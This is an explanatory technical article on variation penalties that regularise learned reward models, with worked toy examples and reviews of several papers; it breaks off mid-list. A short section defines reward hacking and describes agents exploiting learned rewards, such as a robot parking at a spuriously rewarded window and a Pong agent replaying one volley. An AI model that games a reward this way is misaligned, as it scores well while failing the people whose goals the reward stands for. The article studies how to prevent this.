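# Regularising learned reward models so they do not vary where states matter little

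## Why a learned reward varies where nobody asked it to

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how good a state, an action or a text is. Engineers train one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write the goal as a formula. People compare examples of behaviour, the network learns to reproduce their choices, and an agent then learns to maximise the predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. It has since become a standard stage in training chatbots, and Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in detail.

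The comparisons cover only a small fraction of the situations the agent will meet, and the network must assign rewards to the rest. Those rewards often differ between situations even when nobody cares which one occurs, and an agent can learn to seek the higher reward. One remedy is a variation penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows when the predicted reward differs between chosen pairs of states or steps.

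### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a household robot can stand in the hall, by the window, or in the kitchen. At each step it stays where it is or moves to either of the other places. The place is the state, the move is the action, and a policy is a rule that gives the robot a move, or probabilities for each move, in every state. The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards. The owner wants the robot in the kitchen and has no preference between the hall and the window, so her target reward, the one she has in mind, is 1 per step in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The robot has no access to this function.

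What it gets is a comparison of two segments, each three steps long. Segment A runs hall, window, kitchen. Segment B runs hall, hall, hall. The owner picks A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into choices, gives the probability of that pick as

P(A over B) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)),

where G_A and G_B are the returns that the reward model predicts for the two segments. If it predicts 2 for A and 0 for B, the probability is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.881. The preference loss is the cross-entropy between prediction and label, which for a clear choice is minus the logarithm of the probability of the choice the person made: here 0.127. Equal returns would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. When the person calls the segments equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label half and half, and the loss is then lowest at equal returns. This set-up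 has barely changed since: *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) trains its reward models on the same formula and the same loss.

Only the difference between the two sums enters the loss. Write h, w and k for the rewards of hall, window and kitchen. A's return minus B's is (h + w + k) − 3h, so every reward model with w + k − 2h = 2 fits the label exactly as well as every other. That is one equation in three unknowns. Two of its solutions are these:

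| Reward model | Hall | Window | Kitchen | Return of A | Return of B | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Bumpy | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.127 |

The robot now acts for ten steps, starting in the hall. Under the flat model, its best plan is to go to the kitchen and stay there, for a predicted return of 18. Under the bumpy model, the predicted return is 4.5 for the kitchen and 13.5 for the window, so the robot goes to the window and stays there. By the owner's reward, the flat model's plan earns 9 and the bumpy model's plan earns nothing, although both models fit all her feedback perfectly.

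Verma and Metcalf (2024) describe the same failure in general terms in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. They say that with too few labels, training arbitrarily selects one of the many rewards that fit, and that this reward can give the right returns but divide them wrongly among the steps.

### Reward hacking

The robot at the window is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the learned reward while doing badly by the target reward. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the target reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, no two rewards meet this condition unless one of them is constant, so practically every learned reward is hackable by this definition.

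A later definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024), uses a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving, and requires that the stand-in reward initially correlate with the true one. Hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the stand-in but worse than the base policy on the true reward. In their traffic example, the stand-in is average speed and the true reward is commute time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one. It is also closer to what an engineer wants to know, which is whether training on the learned reward made things worse.

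Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem in Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the target reward. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

### Would more labels settle it?

In the three-room case, the answer is yes. If the owner compares a segment that ends at the window with one that stays in the hall throughout, and judges them equal, then w = h. Together with the first label, this gives k = h + 2, which is the flat model up to a constant.

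In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out in general how far comparisons determine the reward. If a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and compares every possible pair of segments, of all lengths, infinitely often, her answers fix the reward of every transition that can physically occur. Her mistakes make this possible, because how often she picks segment A over segment B reveals how much better A is. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the returns, so more rewards remain compatible with her answers. Such error-free labellers are common in experiments, where researchers often use a hand-coded target reward to produce the labels.

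So the bump at the window comes from scarce data, and no limit theorem implies that it would persist with more. But data is usually scarce. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds and between several hundred and several thousand comparisons per task, covering less than 1% of what the agent did. Skalse and colleagues do not settle how much a finite set of comparisons determines about the reward. Between the labelled clips, the learned reward depends on the network's architecture, its random initialisation and any other terms in the training loss.

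### Why small weights are not enough

A regulariser is a term added to the training loss to favour some solutions over others when the labels leave a choice. The usual one, ℓ2 regularisation, penalises the sum of the network's squared weights. Christiano and colleagues used it, adjusting its strength so that the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. In some domains they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both methods discourage the network from memorising its labels, but neither targets the window.

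In the toy case, a weight penalty favours the bumpy model over the flat one. Suppose the reward model has one weight per place, so that the weights are the rewards. The sum of squares is then 4 for the flat model and 2.5 for the bumpy one. The smallest sum of squares among all models with the same fit is 0.67, at h = −2/3 and w = k = 1/3. That solution gives the window and the kitchen equal rewards, because both appeared in the winning segment and splitting the reward between them keeps each weight small. A robot that learns from it has no reason to go on to the kitchen. A penalty on the squared difference between the hall and window rewards is lowest for the flat model, at 0, compared with 2.25 for the bumpy model and 1 for the model with the smallest sum of squares.

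In a deep network, weights correspond even less closely to particular states. Small weights limit how steep the reward can be, but they limit it everywhere, and the limit depends on the units of the input. A weight of 0.01 on a pixel that runs from 0 to 255 can change the reward by 2.55, but only by 0.01 if the pixel is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Language-model developers also regularise the policy, typically by penalising drift from a reference model. This restrains the agent but does not remove the unwanted variation in the learned reward.

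### Variation that does no harm

Some differences between two reward functions do not affect what an agent should do, and penalising them is useless or harmful.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the segments being compared have equal length and the episodes have a fixed length. With equal segments, both returns shift by the same amount, so the preference loss does not change. With fixed-length episodes, every policy gains the same total. If episodes vary in length, the constant can change which policy earns the most. For example, if arriving in the kitchen ended the episode and 1 were added to every reward in the flat model, going straight there would earn 1 + 3 = 4, while staying in the hall until the tenth step would earn 9 + 3 = 12. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows formally that, where episodes vary in length, a model that explains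 choices by summed reward cannot recover the constant from the labels, so the choice among shifted rewards is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks, though their concern was slightly different: an episode that ends when the robot falls over already gives the agent information about the goal. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, also warns against variable-length environments.

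Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change the preference loss. Doubling the flat model's rewards widens the gap between A and B from 2 to 4 and lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Fitting the labels therefore increases the scale of the rewards, and a penalty on differences counteracts this.

The third kind of harmless change can look alarming on a plot. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

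γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition, potential shaping, leaves the optimal policy as it was. They also proved a converse: any other addition can produce a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. The reason it works is short. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in s by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

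With γ = 1 and potentials of 0 for the hall, 4 for the window and 1 for the kitchen, moving from hall to window earns an extra 4, from window to kitchen −3, and from kitchen back to hall −1. Staying put earns nothing extra, and the round trip sums to 0. Course slides from Brown University (2024) present this as the intuition behind the theorem, since shaping must not reward going round in circles. With γ = 0.9, arriving at the window earns an extra 3.6, and every step spent there afterwards loses 0.4. Discounted over an endless stay, those losses total 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which cancels the bonus. The bumpy model's 1.5 per step at the window is dangerous because no later loss cancels it.

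Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a goal but no punishment for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Two limits apply. First, over a finite episode the shaping terms cancel except at the ends, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) after T steps, and the first term fades only in long discounted episodes. In a ten-step episode with γ = 1, a robot under the flat model would gain by jumping from the kitchen to the window at the last step, because it would give up 2 and collect 3. Second, shaping applies to moves between states, so a model that scores each place by itself, in a flat where every place leads to every other, cannot express any shaping beyond a constant. None of that model's bumps can therefore be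 excused as shaping.

Shaping can also be useful. If Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, the agent can tell from the shaped reward at each step whether it has made a mistake, which makes learning easy. Christiano and colleagues found that, with 1,400 synthetic labels, their robots did slightly better when trained on the learned reward than on the true one, and suggested that the learned reward was perhaps better shaped. A penalty that removed every difference in reward would also remove this benefit.

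### EPIC distance

Since two rewards can look different and be equivalent, subtracting one from the other is a poor comparison. Training an agent on each is slow, and when the agent fails it is hard to know whether the reward or the training was at fault. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC distance, which needs no agent. It first replaces each reward R by a canonical version,

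C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the expectation runs over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. The added terms cancel any potential shaping and any constant. It then takes the correlation ρ of the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, shift and positive scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, provided the coverage includes the transitions that the agent will make. *STARC* (2023) restates the same measure as three operations: canonicalise, normalise, compare.

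For rewards that depend only on the place, the calculation reduces to an ordinary correlation. With equal coverage of the three places, the flat model's distance from the owner's target reward is 0 and the bumpy model's is 0.77, although the preference loss could not distinguish the two models. If the window makes up only 1% of the coverage, the bumpy model's distance falls to 0.28.

Gleave and colleagues built a larger example of this problem. In a maze with a wall, their reward "Mirage" matches the target reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the target, measured on the transitions of a randomly moving agent, was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 of a reward model trained on comparisons. Yet agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the target and −5.6 for those trained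 on the comparison-based model. The distance revealed the problem only when it was measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, where it rose to 0.40. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects to wide coverage because computing the canonical form involves evaluating a learned reward on transitions far from its training data, where its values are unreliable.

EPIC distance requires a target reward for comparison, which is missing outside the laboratory. A variation penalty instead relies on a guess about where the reward should be flat. Verma and Metcalf use a forward model, a network that predicts the next state, to estimate which states matter. The strength of the penalty, set by a multiplier λ, also has to be chosen. If the penalty covers every pair of places, a large enough λ flattens the reward for the kitchen as well as the window, and the preference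 loss rises back to 0.693, the same as a coin toss. If it covers only the hall and the window, even a very large λ does not flatten the kitchen's reward.

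## Penalising differences between neighbouring or similar states

The simplest variation penalties need no estimate of which states matter. They assume that two states should have similar rewards if one follows the other, if they are close together, or if they belong to similar stretches of behaviour.

### Consecutive states

An early penalty of this kind comes from robotics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained neural networks to infer a cost from demonstrations of a task, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Since a penalty on the size of the weights often helped too little here as well, they penalised the cost itself, along every demonstration and every trajectory that the robot tried:

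g = Σ [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²,

where x_t is the state at step t and c(x_t) is its cost. The expression in square brackets is the second difference, the change over one step minus the change over the step before. It is zero whenever the cost rises or falls by the same amount at each step, so a steady slope is free and only bends cost anything.

Segment A of the three-room example runs hall, window, kitchen. The flat model's rewards there are 0, 0 and 2, so its squared second difference is 4. The bumpy model's are 0, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 6.25. A third model, with rewards 0, 2/3 and 4/3, fits the owner's label equally well and has a penalty of 0. A robot trained on it goes to the kitchen and stays there, so the penalty has corrected the policy. But the owner never intended to reward the window, which now gets 2/3 per step only because the robot passed it on the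 way to the kitchen.

A longer segment shows this side effect more clearly. Suppose a segment has five steps and something of value happens only at the third, so the target reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The rewards in each row below sum to 1, so if the other segment in the comparison earns 0, the preference loss is 0.313 in every row.

| Reward at steps 1 to 5 | Absolute first differences, summed | Absolute second differences, summed | Squared second differences, summed |
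|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 (correct) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct reward has the highest penalty in every column. In the second row, the state just before the event has the same reward as the event, so an agent that can linger there collects reward while nothing happens. More labels can limit this spread of reward to nearby states. If the states before the event also occur in the losing segment, raising their reward increases both returns equally and does not improve the fit, so the event has to keep most of its reward.

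Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes in slope are sometimes desirable, but report that slowly changing costs captured every behaviour in their experiments, which were smooth arm movements lasting five seconds, with 20 steps per second. When they removed the penalty in simulations of reaching for a target and pushing a peg into a hole, performance fell in all four settings they tried, and the arm failed to insert the peg. Their trials on a real robot, which placed dishes in a rack and poured almonds into a cup, always used the penalty, so they cannot isolate its effect.

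They also added a term for tasks that end when the robot reaches some condition. Its purpose is to make the cost fall at every step of a demonstration:

g_mono = Σ [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]².

As printed, the formula is weaker, because it penalises the cost only for rising by more than 1 in a single step. A cost that rose by 0.5 at every step would incur no penalty. The last sign would have to be a plus to require a fall of at least 1. This term improved performance in three of the four settings. It is unsuitable for repeated motions such as walking, where the body returns to nearly the same state after each stride, because a cost that depends on the state cannot keep falling when the states repeat.

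Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, carried penalties on time differences over to rewards learned from ranked pairs. Their task was capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. They recorded 50 games in which a person directed one team, trained a policy to imitate that person, and then made the policy choose at random more or less often. Games with more random choices ranked as worse, except that they discarded pairs in which the score contradicted the ranking. They trained a reward model on the remaining pairs with the preference loss and this penalty:

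10 × mean |R(s_{t+1}) − R(s_t)| + 20 × mean |R(s_{t+2}) − 2R(s_{t+1}) + R(s_t)|.

The penalty was added because the games were long. To save computation, training kept only one time step in 40, and the preference loss cannot tune the rewards of the skipped states. However, the penalty as defined is computed over the same pairs of trajectories, so it affects the skipped states only indirectly, through how the network behaves between samples. The samples are also far apart. The simulator updates ten times a second, so neighbouring samples are four seconds apart, and a boat at full speed covers six metres in that time.

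Unlike squared differences, the absolute first differences of a reward that rises from 0 to 1 sum to 1 whether the rise takes one step or four. Penalising them therefore discourages movement up and down, not sudden rises. Penalising absolute second differences does discourage sudden rises, because they sum to 2 for a sudden rise (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and to 0 for a gradual one (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1). These penalties are better suited to a game in which a team gains and keeps an advantage than to an isolated event.

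With weights of 10 and 20, the penalty can outweigh the labels. In the five-step example, if the losing segment earns 0 throughout, the correct reward incurs a penalty of 15.8, while a model that guessed at random would have a preference loss of only 0.693. Smaller rewards are enough to rank long trajectories, since a difference of 0.01 per sample over the roughly 188 samples in a full game separates the two returns by 1.88. A constant reward within each game would then satisfy the ranking and the penalty, if the network could tell the games apart. Another term in the loss works against that solution, because it requires the last state of a won game to earn more than the starting states and the last state of a lost game to earn less.

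The evidence for this penalty is limited. Crowley and colleagues plotted the learned reward over one game, with and without each component, and the full method gave a less noisy curve that followed the captures more clearly. They did not train an agent on the reward, leaving that to future work. Their three games with real boats on the Charles River ended in a win, a loss and a draw, but the boats ran the imitation policy, so these results don't measure how useful the learned reward is.

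### States that lie close together

A penalty on time differences acts only on states that an agent has visited in succession. A Lipschitz limit covers every pair of states:

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ K‖s − s′‖.

The constant K is the steepest slope that the reward may have. Checking every pair is impossible, so engineers use substitutes.

One is the gradient penalty, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced for image generators in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). It adds

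λ E[(‖∇r(x)‖ − 1)²],

where ∇r(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, at points between real and generated examples. In reward learning, these become points between the expert's data and the agent's. The square punishes deviations on both sides, so a slope of 0 costs as much as a slope of 2. A penalty meant only to cap the slope would replace the term inside the square with max(0, ‖∇r(x)‖ − 1).

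Another substitute is to penalise the network's weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network whose activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on K. For example, if two layers have norms of 2 and 3, the slope cannot exceed 6. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) proposed penalising the sum of the squared norms. The bound holds even in unvisited states, but it's often loose, and the penalty cannot lower the slope in only one region.

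A penalty averaged over sampled points can miss a narrow spike in the reward or cost. A worst-case penalty instead uses the largest difference in reward or cost between each state and any point in a small ball around it. *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (2021) brought smoothness penalties into imitation learning for both the learned cost and the policy.

All these methods assume that distance in the input is a fair guide to difference in value. The peg task of Finn and colleagues shows where this breaks down. Their hand-written target cost, which generated the demonstrations, was

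wd² + v log(d² + α),

where d is the distance between the peg and its target position, and w, v and α are constants. They found that a cost this complex was necessary for the precision the task demands. The slope of the logarithmic part is 2vd/(d² + α), which peaks at v/√α when d = √α. If v is 1 and α is 0.0001 square metres, for example, the slope is 100 per metre at a distance of one centimetre and 4 per metre at half a metre. A uniform limit loose enough for the last centimetre therefore allows 25 times the necessary slope at half a metre, and a limit tight enough for the rest of the table removes the precision at the hole. A penalty on time differences can tolerate such a cost if the arm slows down near the hole, because the cost then changes little from one step to the next.

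Walls cause a similar problem. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but the path between them may be long.

In imitation learning, a limit on the reward also determines what it means for the agent to resemble the expert. Adversarial methods look for the reward under which the expert outscores the agent by the most, and the agent then learns to close the gap. With no limit on the reward, the gap could be made infinite by multiplying every reward by a larger number. Garg and colleagues set out in *IQ-Learn* (2021) how each limit turns the gap into a known statistical distance between the two patterns of behaviour:

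| Limit on the reward | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| Values between fixed bounds | Total variation |
| Slope of at most 1 | Wasserstein-1 |
| Penalty on the mean squared reward | χ² (chi-squared) |

Suppose the expert is always in the kitchen, one metre from the window and three metres from the hall. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap between the expert's reward and the agent's is 2, whether the agent is at the window or in the hall. If the reward can instead change by at most 1 per metre, the largest gap is 1 at the window and 3 in the hall. This Lipschitz limit therefore rewards the agent for getting closer to the expert, which helps it learn if being closer means progress but misleads it if there is a wall between the window and the kitchen.

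The squared penalty does not compare neighbouring states, so a constant reward of 5 still incurs a penalty of 25. If the penalty averages over only the expert's data, it does not restrain the reward in states the expert never visits. *LS-IQ* (2023) analyses a version that averages over a mixture of the expert's and the agent's data, which keeps the distance between the expert's distribution and the mixture bounded.

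In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tested the gradient penalty on five simulated walking robots with three adversarial methods. They learned each reward from ten demonstrations, then used it to train a new agent from scratch in a simulator with altered body masses. The penalty increased the return in the altered simulator in 11 of the 15 combinations of robot and method. With AIRL, the return rose from −3 to 3,388 for the two-legged Walker2d and from 78 to 3,383 for the one-legged Hopper, but fell from 4,452 to 1,789 for the Humanoid. These are averages over five random seeds with wide spreads (both Humanoid figures have standard deviations above 1,600), and they use the penalty weight that performed best for each robot. Even so, the Humanoid result suggests that a penalty that usually helps can greatly reduce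 performance on a particular task.

A gridworld experiment by Ovinnikov and colleagues suggests how a spectral-norm penalty can fail. Five groups of 50 demonstrations all travelled horizontally towards a goal on the right. Without regularisation, and with an ℓ2 penalty, the learned reward fitted the paths in the data. The spectral-norm penalty produced a tidier reward map but lost the horizontal gradient that would guide the agent right. The researchers judged this from pictures of the reward and did not measure it. This failure is plausible because a strong enough spectral-norm penalty reduces every slope, including the one that leads to the goal. Their own method, which penalises a reward that would need refitting for each group of demonstrators, kept the gradient.

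### Trajectories that resemble each other

Whole trajectories can serve as the things to compare. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2015, start from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of trajectories of unknown quality, such as recordings of ordinary drivers. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and they subtract λ times this penalty from the log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

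R = (1/2n) Σ s(ζ, ζ′) (G(ζ) − G(ζ′))².

Here n is the number of trajectories, G(ζ) is the return of trajectory ζ under the learned reward, and s(ζ, ζ′) is a similarity score. Two trajectories with a similarity near 0 add almost nothing to the penalty, even if their returns are very different. The general-purpose similarity is exp(−‖f − f′‖²/2σ), where f and f′ hold the total of each feature along the two trajectories and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance.

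In the highway task, the features record collisions, driving off the road, and use of the left or right lanes. The expert avoids accidents but also keeps to the left, which the target reward does not require. Other drivers' trajectories can therefore supply information that the demonstration lacks. With one demonstration and 20 unlabelled trajectories, adding the penalty improved the algorithm's results once about 15% of the unlabelled trajectories came from the expert's distribution. When none of them did, the penalty made the results worse, and adding more trajectories made them worse still. A large λ also worsened the results because it smoothed the reward too much.

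In this task, Audiffren and colleagues scale the features so that each total lies between 0 and 1, and they set σ to 5 in the similarity score. If the score uses those scaled totals, then with four features no two trajectories can have a similarity below 0.67. The penalty would then pull together the returns of a careful driver and a reckless one almost as strongly as those of two careful drivers. Two trajectories that differ only in one brief collision would count as practically identical, because the collision barely changes the totals.

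A similarity measure designed for the task did better. In a 6 × 6 grid with a pit in the middle, a safe path goes round the edge and turns only once. The measure compared trajectories by their number of turns, and the advantage over the unpenalised algorithm was larger than in the highway task. However, this measure already includes much of the answer, because its designer had to know that the number of turns separates good paths from bad ones.

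The printed update rule adds the penalty itself to the reward weights, but gradient ascent on the stated objective would subtract the penalty's gradient. Anyone implementing the method should therefore rederive the update from the objective.

### Structure in place of labels

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and refines a reward model using only such assumptions. Its method, SAFT, starts from a vision-language model, which turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the current image and a description of the goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". These rewards tend to be noisy. After each batch of the agent's experience, SAFT uses one of two losses to adjust 180,000 added parameters in a model of 86 million.

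The proportionality loss, which they call Reward Lipschitz Regularization, takes a window of consecutive states and compares every pair in it:

L = Σ ( |r̃_i − r̃_j| / (‖s̃_i − s̃_j‖ + ε) − 1 )².

The tildes mean that each reward and each coordinate of the state has been divided by its average over the window, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Despite its name, the loss does more than impose a Lipschitz limit, because it also penalises rewards that change too little. Take two states at a scaled distance of 0.5 and ignore ε. The loss is 0 if their scaled rewards differ by 0.5, and 1 if they differ by 1 or are equal. A completely flat reward is therefore penalised as much as one that is twice as steep as it should be, as with the two-sided gradient penalty.

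SAFT's loss requires a slope because there are no labels during fine-tuning to stop the reward from collapsing to a constant, which would satisfy a one-sided limit perfectly. A one-sided limit is fairly safe when added to a preference loss, because the labels prevent this collapse. But reflecting every reward in the window about their average leaves the average and all the absolute differences unchanged. A reward that falls towards the goal therefore has the same loss as its mirror image that rises, so the direction has to come from the original model.

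The scaling can also let one coordinate dominate the distance. A coordinate that averages close to zero over the window, such as the velocity of a car rocking back and forth, becomes very large after the division.

The augmentation loss uses symmetry instead of distance:

L = β std(r(o), r(o⁺)) − (1 − β) std(r(o), r(o⁻)).

Here std is the standard deviation, o is an image, o⁺ stands for altered versions that should earn the same reward, and o⁻ for images that should earn a different one. Koussios and colleagues set β to 0.5. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a mirror image is an o⁺ and an upside-down image is an o⁻. Suppose the rewards are 0.30 for the original image, 0.20 for its mirror image and 0.28 for the upside-down image. The loss is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02. If fine-tuning changes the rewards to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss falls to −0.025. The loss would be the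 same if the upside-down image earned 0.35, so with this loss too, whether that image ends up earning more or less than the original depends on the model before fine-tuning.

The designer has to choose the loss that suits the task. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the target reward rises with horizontal position. The proportionality loss is reasonable there, but the augmentation loss is not, because no two distinct positions should earn the same reward. In Reach, where a robot arm moves its hand to a target, all points at the same distance from the target should earn the same reward, even those on opposite sides of it. The proportionality loss would push their rewards apart. The augmentation loss can be used instead, since rotating the image by up to 40 degrees provides suitable o⁺ examples. The same reasoning applies to ReposeCube, where a robot hand turns a cube until a chosen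 side faces up.

| Task | Suitable losses | Loss in the main results | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Both | Augmentation | 0.431 | 0.278 | 5,608 |
| MountainCar | Proportionality | Proportionality | 0.311 | 0.233 | 670 |
| Reach | Augmentation | Augmentation | 0.344 | 0.313 | 13,516 |
| ReposeCube | Augmentation | Augmentation | 0.296 | 0.261 | 8,755 |

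The EPIC distance to the target reward fell in all four tasks, by more than the spread across five random seeds. The fall corresponds to a rise in correlation from 0.63 to 0.85 for CartPole, but only from 0.76 to 0.80 for Reach. Koussios and colleagues used random orientations of the cube as test images for ReposeCube. For the other three tasks, they took half the test images from a random policy and half from one trained on the target reward, which is sensible because a narrow range of test images can easily hide a bad reward. CartPole's target reward is minus the squared angular velocity of the pole, which a single still image does not show, so part of the remaining distance may be unavoidable for any reward model that judges images one at a time.

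Agents also learned faster on the refined rewards. In all four tasks, their learning curves were higher than those of agents trained on the original model and of agents trained with an earlier correction that uses a second, neutral description of the scene. However, the refinement roughly doubled training time, from 29 to 63 hours for ReposeCube.

These gains were measured on vision-language models that Koussios and colleagues had first trained on the target reward until an agent could partly solve the task. SAFT itself then ran without access to that reward. They also tried the same model as downloaded, and in CartPole agents then learned the task only with SAFT. When they varied the amount of initial training, they found a middle range in which agents failed with the original model but succeeded after SAFT, and below that range they failed even with SAFT.

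The savings in labels also need careful interpretation. They are the number of comparisons that a rival method needed to match SAFT, with an artificial labeller that used the target reward to choose its answers. Each comparison was between one image and the next. Successive images of a slow movement are nearly identical, so each answer carries little information, and a person comparing well-chosen segments might need far fewer comparisons.

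Only the MountainCar row of the table uses the proportionality loss, so the table gives less support for smoothness penalties than it appears to. Koussios and colleagues compared the proportionality and augmentation losses in CartPole, over two seeds. Both improved on the original model, but the augmentation loss did better, and combining them brought no further gain. The proportionality loss worked better with larger windows in both tasks where it can be used, up to 32 steps in CartPole and 500 in MountainCar. Averaging the original model's rewards over an image and its altered versions, without any training, did worse than fine-tuning with the augmentation loss.

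## Estimating how much each state matters

To make a variation penalty act mainly on unimportant states, an engineer needs an importance score for each state. Methods for computing this score differ in what they train on and in whether a state must matter to the future, the person's label, the agent's next move or a particular outcome.

A larger flat helps to compare them. The household robot now starts in a hall whose only exit is a doorway to a passage, with the kitchen at the far end. A screen in the passage flickers at random, and the robot observes its brightness. An alcove off the passage holds a fragile vase. The owner's target reward is still 1 per step in the kitchen, but she would also count a broken vase as −20. No comparison so far has included the alcove.

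### Attention in a forward model

A forward model, which predicts the next state, needs no labels, because every step the agent takes provides a training example. When the model is a transformer, some researchers use its attention weights as importance scores.

Attention is the operation that combines information from different steps. For each step, the network computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the step's data by learned matrices. To predict what follows the last step, it compares the last step's query with the key of every step, which gives one score per step. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the resulting weights sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. Here is an invented example with four steps, in which each value is a single number (in a real network it is a vector):

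| Step | Place | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 2 | Doorway | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 3 | Passage | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | Kitchen | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 2 |

The output is 1.49, and later layers turn it into a prediction of the fifth state. Training adjusts the matrices to make such predictions more accurate. In this example, the doorway has the largest weight, so it would count as the most important step.

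Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, used the simplest version of this idea. They trained a reconstruction model with one attention layer and one set of weights alongside the agent. The model predicts the last state of a segment from all the earlier ones, and the attention weight on each earlier state is its importance. They defined important states as those the agent visits often, and chose attention because, they say, the weight on a past state correlates with how often it occurs together with the predicted state.

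They also tried describing each state by a few yes-or-no facts that a person would recognise, such as "at the top edge". In their 8 × 8 gridworld, this produced a better learned reward than raw observations did. However, their eight facts all concern edges and corners, so the 36 interior cells have identical descriptions.

Frequency is a questionable measure of a state's importance. Zhang and Kashima (2023) point out in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* that it ignores the task. An agent may need to reach one particular state, such as the goal of a maze, that is far outnumbered by unimportant states.

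In 2024, Verma and Metcalf dropped the appeal to frequency and looked for states that predict the future. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, adapts an existing transformer world model that predicted the next state, the reward and the discount factor. They removed the reward and discount outputs, since the reward model was itself still changing, and also left rewards out of the inputs. The procedure has five steps:

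1. An encoder, a small network with two hidden layers, compresses each observation to 32 numbers, and a decoder learns to recover the observation from them. Both train on the agent's initial exploration, which lasts 10,000 steps, and then stay fixed.
2. A transformer reads the compressed states and the actions so far and predicts the next compressed state. Its loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the encoder's output for the state that actually followed.
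3. Every 2,000 steps, the transformer trains further on the agent's replay buffer, a store of past experience. The same buffer supplies the segments for comparison, so the method needs no extra data from the environment.
4. To score a segment, usually 50 steps long, the program feeds it in one step at a time and records the attention weights at the last step. Every step has one weight for its state and one for its action, and the program adds them.
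5. It averages these sums over the transformer's layers.

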